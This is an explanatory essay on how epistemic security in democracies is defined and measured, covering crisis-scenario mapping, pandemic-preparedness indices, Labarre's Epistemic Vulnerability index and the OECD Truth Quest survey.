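# Epistemic security in democratic societies: how it is defined and how it might be measured

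## What epistemic security means

Epistemic security is a society's capacity to avert threats to the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Researchers and policy institutes apply the term mainly to democracies, where the response to a pandemic or a bank run depends on many people having roughly the same understanding of what is happening. An epistemic threat is anything that interferes with those processes, intentionally or not, such as a foreign influence campaign or a slow collapse of trust in experts. A society's information ecosystem consists of the people, technologies and outputs through which it makes, shares and uses information. There is no agreed way to measure how secure such an ecosystem is, partly because writers do not all define epistemic security the same way.

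### The 2020 definition

The definition comes from *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a report by Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin and four co-authors. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, published it in October 2020. The report grew out of a collaboration between the institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

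*Tackling misinformation during crisis*, CSER's summary for general readers, blames the slow public response to COVID-19 on false claims about cures and face coverings and on the silencing of important sources. Its underlying argument is that a democracy spreads its decisions over many people and bodies, who are unlikely to act together unless they share beliefs about what the crisis is and whether a proposed response would work. CSER also had a practical reason for starting from crises, which is that weaknesses in how a society handles information are hard to see in calm times. The authors therefore worked through hypothetical crises in workshops.

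Under their definition, a society is epistemically secure if it "reliably averts threats" to the four processes. "Averts" makes security depend on how a society handles threats, so a country that has faced none has not yet shown that it is secure. "Reliably" means that averting one threat by luck is not enough, but the definition leaves open how often a society may fail and still qualify.

Seger and colleagues count as "threats" both adversaries and "blunderers", people who spread bad information by mistake. Seger's December 2022 magazine article, *Exploring epistemic security*, gives the example of the Oxford Circus panic of 2017. Two men shouted at each other on a London Underground platform, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. The shoppers were already nervous because the official terrorism threat level was "severe". Nobody planned the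 panic, so an analyst who counted only hostile campaigns would miss it.

The four processes can also fail separately. Scientists and journalists produce information, and broadcasters, platforms and messaging apps distribute it. People acquire the information when it reaches them and they take it in, and then assess whether to believe it. The possibility of fakery alone can make assessment go wrong. Seger notes that claims that videos were fake helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

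A shorter version of the definition, on CSER's web page for the report, leaves out acquisition. This omission matters because people may not read accurate advice even when it is widely published. The processes can also move in opposite directions. In 2022, Seger thought that the world was better than ever at producing and spreading useful knowledge, but that recipients could not tell good sources from bad. A single score would average these changes and obscure both the improvement and the decline.

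### Four themes and seven recommendations

Four weaknesses came up repeatedly in the workshops. Adversaries and blunderers can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Information is so abundant that attention has become scarce. This makes it harder to get an essential message to everyone who needs it, and it rewards publishers for favoring eye-catching content over truth. Insular communities form quickly and last, and their strong group identity leads members to reject challenges to the accepted view. Finally, recommendation algorithms and text-generating systems make it harder to tell which sources deserve trust.

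The last two weaknesses arise from ordinary mental shortcuts. People short of time tend to believe what many others seem to believe, or what those close to them believe. These shortcuts usually work well, but automated accounts can make a belief look more popular than it is, and appeals to group identity can make outsiders' corrections look like attacks.

Seger and colleagues made seven recommendations, three of which concern the information itself. These are to deter people from spreading unsupported or fabricated claims, help people recognise trustworthy sources, and "signal boost" reliable information that bears on decisions. CSER's examples of possible measures include penalties for knowingly spreading falsehoods, fines for news organisations that skip minimum fact-checks, and certificates for "epistemically responsible" sources. For signal boosting, CSER suggests borrowing methods from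 fields that already test claims, such as replication in science and evidential thresholds in the courts.

The paper also recommends that governments monitor epistemic systems and build up two analytical skills. One is systems mapping, which means drawing the actors, information flows and influences in a situation to see how a failure would spread. The other is red-teaming, which means working through a scenario from an adversary's point of view to find weak points. The remaining recommendations are to line up expert advisers before a crisis and to fund interdisciplinary research groups. The paper warns against treating the problem as a list of threats with a fix for each, because fixing one weakness can make another worse.

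Monitoring comes closest to measurement. CSER describes it as watching new technologies and platforms, forecasting their effect on collective action, and following narratives that could undermine a response. But CSER gives no unit, baseline or threshold, so an official who followed its advice could not tell whether Britain was more epistemically secure this year than last.

The gap was still open in 2026. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) repeats the call for working metrics and lists five candidates:

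- authenticity coverage, the share of widely seen media that carries a verifiable record of its origin;
- correction latency, the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic;
- manipulation susceptibility, the change in belief or behaviour when researchers expose people to synthetic content under controlled conditions;
- verification load, the effort that checking a claim demands, including the burden on honest people whom the checks wrongly flag;
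- attribution stability, how dependably investigators can trace content to its source as adversaries adapt.

These proposals give no figures and tend to focus on synthetic media. Measuring authenticity coverage would have detected nothing at Oxford Circus, where the harm came from text posts by frightened people.

The same lack shows up in work on science, a main producer of reliable information. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) studies the slow weakening of science with ideas from engineering and ecology, and proposes adding red-teaming from epistemic security studies. It concludes that early-warning indicators of a collapse do not yet exist and must be built and validated. It also shows why counting papers is a poor way to measure the production of reliable information. Researchers in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine publish about 3.5 million journal articles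 a year, which would make that production look healthy. Yet when a large team of psychologists repeated published experiments, only 36 of 97 results held up by the usual test of statistical significance.

### How later definitions differ

Seger has since reworded the definition several times, and the versions are not equivalent. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) defined epistemic security as the resilience of a society's epistemic systems to harmful interference, and argued that the level a society needs to cope with crises is rising. Resilience usually includes recovery. If a false rumour spreads through a city on Monday and almost nobody believes it by Wednesday, the city failed to avert the threat but may well have been resilient to it. A measure of security in this sense should therefore include how quickly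 a society recovers from threats as well as how often it averts them.

*Epistemic security 2029* (2025), from the London cross-party think tank Demos, describes epistemic security in terms of healthy and robust "information supply chains" within the UK and resilience to adverse influences. Its list of weak points includes a shrunken news industry and gaps in regulation. On this view, the health of local newspapers is part of epistemic security, whereas in the 2020 account it could be one of many causes of it.

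*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a Demos report made with the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), defines epistemic security as a society's "collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Unlike the 2020 definition, this one doesn't mention threats. A country with no statistics office and hardly any scientists could meet the 2020 definition by protecting the little it knows very well, but it would do badly on this one. Less than a month later, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) described the term as the protection of information ecosystems, supply chains and infrastructure. Protection is an activity, which one could assess by looking at laws and budgets, whereas an ability has to show in results. Seger was probably summarising for different readers rather than proposing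 rival theories, but anyone building a measure has to choose between the two definitions.

In October 2025, Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a guest report for Demos. Higgins and Martin (2025) treat epistemic security as a society's collective ability to keep its knowledge safe, and hold that a democracy without it hollows out. They reduce democracy to three functions: verification, deliberation and accountability. The Ecologist's *Speaking truth to power*, which describes Higgins's ideas, defines verification as a shared commitment to evidence and deliberation as the capacity to reason together in good faith. Accountability is the ability to make those in power answer for their actions. Each function can be substantial, meaning that it works; performative,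 meaning that it has become mainly a show; or simulated, meaning that only an imitation is left.

The framework is broader than the 2020 definition. Its verification function corresponds fairly closely to assessment in that definition, but a country could check facts very well and still have no way to remove a corrupt minister. Higgins and Martin also require that the three functions be obvious to the public and trusted by it. Opinion surveys are therefore relevant but not sufficient, since citizens could trust a convincing imitation of these functions.

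Epistemic security is related to information integrity but distinct from it. According to *Epistemic security*, a page in a toolkit from the Global Forum for Media Development, information integrity concerns the quality of content, while epistemic security concerns the stability of the system by which a society comes to know things. The two depend on each other, but they can differ at a given moment. For example, a sample of today's news can be accurate while the newspapers that produced it are going bankrupt.

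### Why the choice of definition decides what to measure

Suppose society A faces 100 disinformation campaigns in a year and stops 90 of them, while society B faces five and stops none. If all the campaigns are about the same size, B has half as much disinformation in circulation, because five campaigns reach the public there and ten do in A. A researcher who sampled what people see would rank B higher. Under the 2020 definition, A is more secure because it averts 90% of threats and B averts none. If each society then faced 50 campaigns and stopped the same share as before, five would reach the public in A and all 50 would in B.

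Five campaigns are not many to judge by. If B's true chance of stopping any one of them were 45%, and the campaigns were independent, it would still stop none of the five in about one year in twenty. A 45% chance is well below A's record, so the ranking probably stands, but B's low score is much less certain than A's high one. In general, countries that face few campaigns provide little evidence about how secure they are.

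The example also assumes that B is simply lucky to have few enemies. If B faces only five campaigns because heavy penalties deterred another 95, then it averted those 95 too, using the method that Seger and colleagues recommend first. Campaigns that never started are hard to count, and some epistemic threats, such as the erosion of trust in expertise, cannot be counted as separate events. The stopping rate fits the definition better than the amount of falsehood in circulation does, but it is considerably harder to observe.

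Researchers would need still other data to apply the later definitions. For resilience, they would need to know how quickly the public in A and B recovered from the campaigns that got through. For the 2026 "collective ability", they would need to know what reliable information each society produces, which the campaign figures don't measure.

### Who judges what is reliable

Most of these definitions depend on the word "reliable", and somebody has to decide what counts as reliable. This is more worrying when the subject is treated as a matter of security, and CSER addresses its advice to "government actors (or other guardians of reliable information production and exchange)". A government that fines news organisations for poor fact-checking must first decide what good fact-checking is, and it may use that power against its critics. Bartoszewicz (2024) gives some grounds for suspicion, observing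 in *Epistemic Security and the Monopoly on Knowledge* that national security has long been a convenient justification for all sorts of factional interests.

Stephen Turner of the University of South Florida puts the objection most sharply in *Epistemic Coercion* (2024), which argues that the campaign against COVID-19 misinformation brought real suppression of knowledge to nominally free societies, under bland names such as "curation" and "cognitive security". Because changing minds is difficult, Turner argues, coercion usually aims to stop ideas from spreading, by blocking publication, discrediting the source or threatening the speaker. People judge an idea partly by whether others take it seriously, so silence among dissenters looks like agreement. Turner also charges that much of the vocabulary was designed to hide partisanship. This is harder to establish because it is a claim about motives,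 but the mechanism does not depend on it, since well-meaning officials who silenced dissent would create the same false impression of agreement.

Some past cases support the worry. Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a philosophy dissertation on the use of state power against information threats, recalls that at least two major platforms temporarily removed content that probed the origin of COVID-19. The removals gave evidence to people who already believed that the government controlled speech, and so damaged the public-health effort they were meant to protect. In April 2022 the US government announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics attacked the very idea of disinformation as partisan, online propaganda added to the attacks, and the government suspended the board within weeks and later closed it. Buzzell argues that a narrow idea of security cannot keep up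 with threats from outside the traditional security domains, while a broad one "risks authoritarianism".

The 2020 definition gives part of an answer. A censor who blocks accurate reports interferes with distribution, and one who fakes a consensus interferes with assessment, so state control of information can itself be an epistemic threat. A government that silenced its critics in the name of epistemic security would therefore reduce it. CSER's complaint about muzzled sources also suggests that such control can be a threat.

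Seger and colleagues also give a more direct answer. They write that judgements about what is reliable and relevant will most often benefit from the input of diverse communities and interest groups, and CSER adds that signal boosting means engaging "head-on" with people's different views of what makes information true and useful. This advice is a sensible but limited check on a single ministry or party that wants its own view accepted as fact. It appears in the recommendation on signal boosting, not in the one on raising costs, which contains CSER's penalties and fines and where abuse would do the most harm. It gives no rule for the hard cases, in which the communities disagree. It also does not explain how to treat insular communities, which Seger and colleagues list as a weakness but which are presumably among the diverse groups to be consulted.

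The measures differ in how sure officials must be about what is true. Joshi, in *The Censor's Burden*, argues that justified censorship requires a standard of evidence even higher than knowledge, so an official who knows a claim is false may still lack sufficient grounds to suppress it. If Joshi is right, few penalties for false statements would meet this standard. Publicising well-tested advice or paying for local reporting does not require such certainty, because neither silences anyone.

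Buzzell would replace the question "what is disinformation?" with "what is a healthy information environment?", and rejects the complaint that protecting such an environment is paternalistic. Paternalism overrides people's choices for their own good, whereas a healthy information environment is a good that people share and depend on. That seems right, but it settles only whether a state may intervene and leaves open who decides what "healthy" means. GFMD proposes independent oversight and sunset clauses, under which special powers lapse unless legislators renew them. These safeguards limit the damage from bad decisions, even if no perfect decision-maker can be found.

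Researchers who want to measure epistemic security face a milder form of the same problem. To report how much mis/disinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive) circulates, they must first decide which items are false. They could postpone that decision by measuring how long the public takes to settle a disputed claim, but the public can settle on something untrue.

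## Judging a society by how it would cope in a crisis

Seger et al., who proposed the 2020 definition, would assess a society as a whole by imagining a crisis and tracing how it would unfold. Their main reason is that safeguards can have side effects, as CSER warns. For instance, a bank that denies a rumour also spreads it to customers who hadn't heard it. A checklist that gave a point for each safeguard would miss these effects, and could give full marks to a country whose safeguards undermine one another.

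### How the mapping works

For the 2020 report, organisers from CSER and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory brought together professionals interested in mis/disinformation, information technology or crisis response. The group wrote six scenarios: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

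For each scenario, participants listed the actors and interest groups. They then looked for weak points in how those actors produce and exchange information, drew the ways someone could interfere, and considered what might protect the society. In the map of the health crisis, adversaries are red, the groups fighting the crisis are blue, the public and other affected groups are green, and the places where someone could intervene are yellow.

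Mapping both sides matters because adversaries have weak points too. Suppose a seller of a false cure reaches patients through a messaging app, while the health ministry reaches them through family doctors. The ministry's weak point may be that doctors have no time to talk, and the seller's may be the payment firm that handles the sales. The map shows that a government could help the doctors or put pressure on the payment firm, but it doesn't produce a score.

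### The 2025 exercise

In September 2025, Demos and CETaS gathered 30 experts from industry, academia and government for a similar exercise, and published the results in January 2026. The experts developed four scenarios. The first was a bank run. In the second, the far right carried out a chemical attack, and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates real people) and coordinated disinformation blamed it on a minority. In the third, the legal system broke down because of corrupted digital records and evidence that nobody could verify. In the fourth, a foreign technology superpower used its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

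The chemical-attack scenario has some basis in recent events. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes another CETaS report, which warns that people increasingly use AI tools to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks and similar incidents.

The experts then added possible interventions to their maps. According to Seger, they concluded that no single measure would be enough, but seven areas for intervention came up in all four scenarios:

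- local and regional news;
- media and information literacy;
- provenance, meaning digital signatures and watermarks that show where content came from;
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure;
- management of the risks from AI;
- crisis protocols for online platforms, which settle who is responsible for what;
- government and regulatory preparedness, including emergency plans that cover failures of information as well as physical damage.

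A government that can't tell which crisis is coming would be sensible to choose interventions that help in all four. However, the agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same group of experts worked on all of them. Every scenario also involved digital systems, so cybersecurity was likely to come up each time. Seven areas are also a lot for a government with limited money to take on, since Seger calls each one a massive undertaking.

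### The bank run, link by link

The bank-run scenario shows what an analyst could observe at each stage. It begins with hostile states wearing down confidence in British banks through exaggerated reporting, trolls and targeted disinformation. Platforms and investigators could count the coordinated accounts and estimate their reach. Regular polls of bank customers would be more useful, because a campaign does little damage if nobody believes it.

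Small but real thefts from bank accounts then come to light, and the campaign presents them as proof of a cover-up. Regulators could count such thefts and record how long each bank takes to tell its customers, since delay makes the accusation more believable. Seger notes that small breaches are hard to detect, so any count would probably be too low.

Next, official reassurances fail. Seger cites a finding that only 43% of Britons believe the government is trustworthy, but this general opinion may not predict how savers would react to a statement about their deposits. Researchers could test this reaction more directly by showing a Treasury statement to a random half of a survey sample and asking everyone whether they would withdraw money, though this would measure only intentions.

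Panic spreads through social media, messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures. Seger cites as a precedent a fake video of Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance broadcaster, which led one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. The case shows that a deepfake can persuade an individual, but it doesn't show that one can persuade a crowd. Researchers could measure how fast a public rumour spreads and how soon corrections catch up. They can't do this for encrypted private messages unless users volunteer them.

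Withdrawals and transfers then overload the banks' systems. This is the easiest link to measure, since banks can see withdrawals as they happen and can test how much traffic their systems will bear. Tech Monitor describes a UK study that recommended combining real-time monitoring of social media with transaction tracking to catch the early signs of a run. The study concluded that most institutions were unprepared because they concentrate on cyberattacks and neglect disinformation. *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (Howcroft, 2025) quotes the industry body UK Finance as saying that banks were working hard to manage the risks around AI. A drill with a staged rumour would help to show how well prepared banks are.

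In the last link, one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this to confirm that the system is collapsing. Regulators can compare a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the withdrawals it might face.

The start of this scenario has already happened. In 2019 a WhatsApp message claimed that Metro Bank was "facing a lot of financial difficulties and may be shut down". *Banks grapple with social media risk* reported at the time that depositors lined up to take out cash and empty their safety deposit boxes. The bank was solvent, but its falling share price made the rumour plausible. FinAi News put the queues at only tens of people, so the case is not a precedent for the collapse at the end of the scenario.

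People also tend to overestimate how likely a chain of events is when each step seems plausible. If the hostile campaign is already under way, and each of the other five steps has an 80% chance of following the one before it, the chance of the whole sequence is about one in three. If each step has a 50% chance, it is one in 32. A bank run could start in other ways, so the total risk is higher than the risk of this one sequence. But Seger's explanation that the crisis has not happened because the right factors have not yet aligned could be given for any event that has never happened, however unlikely.

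### The rising threshold

Whether a society would cope depends on the crisis as well as the society. Seger argued in 2023 that epistemic security deserves priority even if its present state isn't especially dire and the threats to it don't get much worse. Seger's reason is that the threshold for epistemic security is rising, meaning that societies need more and more of it to prepare for or respond to the risks they face.

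The important measure is the gap between a society's security and the threshold. Suppose that, on an imaginary scale, its security rises from 60 to 65 while the threshold rises from 50 to 70. The society's security has improved by five points, but it has gone from ten points above the threshold to five points below it.

Changes in banking, for example, could raise T. Officials might have had days to correct a rumour when customers had to queue at a branch, but may have only hours when customers can move their savings by phone. Even if the news were as accurate as before and the customers as sensible, the country would be less able to stop a run.

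The argument could explain why the response to COVID-19 was so fragmented even though, as Seger wrote in 2022, the theoretical capacity to coordinate a response was high. But a society can also fall short because S has dropped, for example because people have become worse at recognising good sources. A failed response shows that S was below T, but not whether S had fallen or T had risen.

To use the argument for measurement, researchers would have to put S and T on the same scale, and nobody has built one. T also varies with the crisis, because a bank run requires calm within hours, while a pandemic requires cooperation for months or years. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a summary of the conference where Seger presented the paper, lists three features of epistemic security: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive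 recipients are to what they receive. A simple average of the three would miss how they interact, since gullibility does readers little harm when almost everything they read is true, but much more when a lot of it is false.

### What a scenario cannot supply

Crisis scenarios have inherent limits as a method. A map of a British bank run doesn't provide a baseline or a probability, and it can't be used to rank Britain against France. *Worst Cases II* (2026), a study by Metis, a strategy institute at the German armed forces' university in Munich, presents its five scenarios as conditional pathways and explicitly leaves their probability open.

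The results also depend on who takes part. Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, 'watchpoints', and interventions*, mapped threats to health in the UK from air pollution, disease and food insecurity. They deliberately recruited experts from a range of fields, but their air-quality group still had more expertise in environmental and political matters than in technology, economics and law. Participants were keen to talk about risks then in the news, such as labour shortages, and neglected others, such as cyberattacks that use AI.

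The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) hopes to make such exercises more consistent. CISA (2023) designed a three-hour game about trust and social cohesion as part of a project to develop a "repeatable and defensible process" for identifying risks and the indicators that go with them. Giving two separately recruited groups the same scenario and comparing their maps would be a good check on repeatability. If the maps differed greatly, they would mostly reflect the participants.

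Seger defends the method partly on its record, writing that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots. The first claim has some support. The newsletter piece *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (distillations/constellations, 2026) traces it to work from 2018, a year or more before the virus appeared. That work included a pandemic scenario with speculation about the disease's origin, a great deal of disinformation and an extra burden on health services. The forecast was right but not very surprising, because governments had been planning for influenza pandemics for years and rumours about origins had accompanied earlier epidemics such as AIDS.

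The Southport claim is weaker. After an isolated act of violence in 2024, officials were slow to release information, people invented stories about the attacker's identity in the meantime, and violence against Muslims and migrants followed. The closest of the six scenarios in the 2020 report is xenophobic ethnic cleansing, which is far graver. "Resembling" a scenario is also a loose standard that many riots would meet. A convincing record would contain dated forecasts with probabilities, including those that failed.

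Finding weak points, as a fire drill does, is a good reason to hold the exercises even if they don't forecast anything. But anyone who defends them this way gives up the claim that they measure how secure a society is.

### Turning maps into things to monitor

A better reply is that researchers can use mapping to decide what to measure. The study by Oliver and colleagues dealt with other kinds of risk, but it shows how this could work. The researchers recruited 36 experts, 12 for each subject, and asked them for "risk cascades", chains of events that end in harm to health. Participants corrected the maps and added interventions and "watchpoints", which are datasets or monitoring schemes that help show whether a cascade is under way. They also scored each cascade for likelihood and impact, and the researchers chose the four highest-scoring cascades in each subject to study more closely. Seven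 workshops produced 39 cascades and, in total, 681 watchpoints and interventions.

The scores address part of the complaint about ranking, although they rank risks within a country, not countries against each other. They are also averages of expert opinion. Oliver and colleagues themselves say that such risks are too complex for the kind of probability estimates that analysts make for conventional ones.

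The participants also considered whether an intervention in one subject would help or harm another. They judged that 34 of 49 biosecurity interventions would also help food security. They found very few clear trade-offs, though many of the effects depended on context. This is mild evidence against the worry that interventions often interfere with one another, but it concerns risks other than those to epistemic security, and the participants predicted these effects rather than observing them.

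Two of the study's limitations matter for anyone who wants to copy it. Participants had too little time for watchpoints, and Oliver and colleagues suggest a separate workshop for these. The method also largely left out compounding risks, in which one slow change makes a system more vulnerable to others. Seger and colleagues recommend mapping specifically to catch such interactions.

Oliver and colleagues also distinguish the state of a system from its resilience. The amount of pollen that reaches crops can look healthy until shortly before it crashes, while a fall in the number of pollinating species would give earlier warning. In an epistemic system, the measure of state might be the share of residents who heard an accurate flood warning last month, and the measure of resilience might be the number of independent local outlets that could carry the next one. If a town's outlets closed one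 by one, the share of residents reached might not change until the last one closed.

### Whether scores taken beforehand predict performance

An indicator is useful for this purpose only if it predicts how societies behave in a real crisis. No test of this exists for epistemic security as a whole, but COVID-19 is a close parallel, because experts had scored many countries' readiness for a pandemic before it began. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared outcomes in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, income and season, and adjusted the share of infected people who died for factors such as age. It then tested the adjusted figures against 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten of social and political conditions.

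The preparedness scores, including the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, had no meaningful relation to infections or to the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer infections. If the relation is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the reduction would have been 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Neither kind of trust had a significant relation to the share of infected people who died.

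Other researchers had already found similar failures. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither score was correlated with mortality or with how quickly countries detected and responded to the disease. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the index produced unfavourable results, and in some the countries with better scores did worse.

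Later work suggests that the failure was less complete. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK over time. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). The sample is small and European, so it doesn't overturn the result for 177 countries, but it shows that how well an index appears to perform can depend on when it is tested.

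*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that better-prepared countries also had more complete figures for infections and deaths, which would make them look worse in any comparison of official totals. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates that correct for under-reporting, so more complete reporting is unlikely to explain their whole result. They also note that the indices were designed to find gaps in a country's defences, not to predict outcomes. An index of epistemic security could likewise fail to predict how well a country would cope if it counted fact-checkers and media-literacy lessons that most people there ignore.

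The evidence doesn't settle whether trust is the right measure to use. The trust surveys that Bollyky and colleagues used date from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have trusted their government because it was handling the pandemic well. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, and still finds lower mortality where people trusted one another more. That makes reverse causation less likely, at least in America. It doesn't rule out a common cause, and Bollyky and colleagues found that low trust in other people is closely associated with income inequality and government corruption.

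Even if trust reduces infections, it may not do so by improving how people handle information. The survey question behind the 40.3% figure asks whether most people can be trusted. Someone who says yes may wear a mask because they expect their neighbours to do the same, and Bollyky and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. Trust in science, which is closer to what the 2020 definition describes, had no statistically significant relation to infections or deaths.

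Trust is valuable only when the source deserves it. If a health ministry recommends a useless treatment, the citizens who trust it most will be the worst informed, so researchers would also need to check how often the ministry's advice is right.

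## Scoring countries with surveys and indicators

In February 2025 Alicia Wanless and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that nobody can say how a new technology has changed an information ecosystem without knowing what the ecosystem was like before. They want baselines, meaning starting measurements that researchers can repeat for decades. Governments have the same problem assessing a whole country as they do assessing a single programme. If pupils can identify 60% of false headlines after media-literacy lessons, a ministry can't tell whether the lessons helped unless somebody tested the pupils beforehand or tested similar pupils who had no lessons.

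Measuring many countries in the same way also lets researchers compare a country that adopts a policy with a similar neighbour that doesn't. If the two later differ, that is some evidence about the policy's effect. Researchers can check the scores against later events too, as they did with the pandemic-preparedness indices.

### The Epistemic Vulnerability index

The political scientist Julien Labarre published an index in 2024 that comes close to a national score for epistemic security. His Epistemic Vulnerability index covers 19 European countries and the United States, and a higher score means a country is more vulnerable. It combines three survey results for each country: how often people think they come across disinformation, how much they distrust the news media, and how many feel unable to tell true news from false, which Labarre calls disorientation. Across all 20 countries, 36,775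 people answered the questions.

The index covers more than falsehoods because people can be badly informed without believing anything false. For example, someone who no longer knows which sources to believe may ignore a real flood warning.

The three results come in different units, so Labarre (2024), in the replication guide *Data Sources*, converts each one into a z-score before adding them with equal weight. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a country lies above or below the average of the 20 countries. The standard deviation measures how widely the countries are spread around that average.

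Suppose 35% of people in a country feel unable to tell true news from false. If the average for all 20 countries is 26% and the standard deviation is six percentage points, the country's z-score for disorientation is (35 − 26) / 6 = 1.5. If it is also one standard deviation above average on perceived exposure and half a standard deviation below average on distrust, its total is 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.

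The actual scores range from −5.19 in Finland to 3.92 in Hungary, and the United States scores 2.47. Some rows in this table are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Country | Perceived exposure | Distrust of news media | Disorientation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | −2.22 | −1.61 | −1.36 | −5.19 |
| Denmark | −0.92 | −1.86 | −1.95 | −4.72 |
| Sweden | −1.47 | −1.21 | 0.84 | −1.83 |
| United Kingdom | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.73 | −0.48 |
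| Romania | 0.46 | 0.52 | −1.31 | −0.33 |
| Hungary | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 3.92 |

Labarre used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the parts of a score rise and fall together, to check whether the three parts belong together. The result was .81, which researchers usually regard as good, and it means that countries with a high value on one part tend to have high values on the others. This doesn't establish that the parts all measure vulnerability, because general discontent with public life might produce the same pattern.

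The scaling also limits the index's use as a baseline. The average score of the 20 countries is always zero, so if the share of people who felt disoriented rose by ten percentage points in every country next year, no score would change. A country could even appear to improve because the others had got worse. Researchers could avoid this by scaling later results with the original year's averages and standard deviations.

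The European answers date from 2018, before the pandemic and before most people had used a chatbot. The American figures come from different surveys with different questions. Europeans chose from four levels of confidence, for instance, while Americans had two options, so the questionnaires may explain some of the difference between the United States and Europe. The guide also contains a small error, as the three parts of the American score add up to 1.64 but the published total is 2.47. The mistake is probably in one of the parts, because the 20 published totals add up to zero, as they should. With a score of 1.64, the United States would be the fifth most vulnerable country instead of the fourth.

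### What goes with a high score

Labarre then used regression, which estimates how the score varies with one feature of a country while holding the others constant. Scores were higher in countries with more ideological distance between parties, fewer parties, and news media more closely tied to political camps. These results were statistically significant at the 5% level. Two others fell narrowly short of that level. The score was 0.034 higher for each extra percentage point of the vote for populist parties, and 0.048 lower for each extra point of public television viewing. On these estimates, if British viewing of public television fell from 46.3% to the American level of 9.6%, the UK's score would rise from −0.48 to 1.28.

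The model accounts for 83% of the variation between countries, but it uses six features to explain only 20 scores. With so few scores, a high percentage is easier to reach, and one unusual country can have a large influence. When Labarre separated left-wing from right-wing populism, only left-wing populism was significantly related to the score. Greece may account for much of that relation, because it had the second-highest score and left-wing populists won 45% of its vote.

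The inputs are also hard to compare across countries. Affective polarisation, or how much people dislike the parties they don't support, was unrelated to the scores, but the figures for it come from elections as far apart as Spain's in 2008 and America's in 2020. The European figures for public television appear to be shares of the television audience, while the American figure comes from a survey of how often people use each news source.

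Even with perfect data, the direction of causation would be unclear. Watching public television may make people better informed, or people who have lost faith in the news may stop watching it. The model also predicts that the United States would score −0.32 if it had as many parties as the Netherlands, but it does not account for the many other ways in which a United States with eight or nine parties would differ from the real one.

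### Agreement with an earlier ranking

The index agrees with an older one, which gives it some support. *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) scored 18 Western democracies on seven conditions expected to hinder the spread of disinformation: low polarisation, little populist communication, high trust in news, strong public broadcasting, large shared audiences for the same news outlets, a small advertising market, and low use of social media for news. The countries fell into three groups. Northern and western Europe and Canada were the most resilient, southern Europe was less so, and the United States, alone in the third group, was the most vulnerable.

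Labarre compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The formula is 1 − 6S / (n³ − n), where n is the number of countries and S is the sum of the squared differences between each country's two ranks. The published result is .916 with S = 38, so n must be 14. The six eastern European countries in Labarre's index, including Hungary, are therefore missing from the comparison.

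The two indices agree very closely for the 14 countries, but they are not independent. Both count trust in the news media, which would tend to make them agree. Labarre also found that distrust and perceived exposure are closely correlated across countries (.81).

### Asking people and testing them

The main doubt about the Epistemic Vulnerability index is whether it measures the property it is named after (its construct validity). As Humprecht and colleagues point out, people who believe a false story won't report it as disinformation in a survey, so a very successful campaign could leave reported exposure low. A good media-literacy course could raise reported exposure, because its students would notice more disinformation. The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The seven conditions explained 83% of the variation in what people reported, but only 40% of the variation in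 experts' ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread.

Researchers can avoid self-reports by giving people claims to judge. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, ran the largest cross-country test of this kind. For *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024), 40,765 people in 21 countries played an online game in January and February 2024. Each player marked 28 claims, laid out like social media posts, as true or false. The claims concerned health, the environment and international affairs, and most came from fact-checking databases.

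Players were right 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Finland did best with 66% and Brazil worst with 54%, a difference of between three and four claims out of 28.

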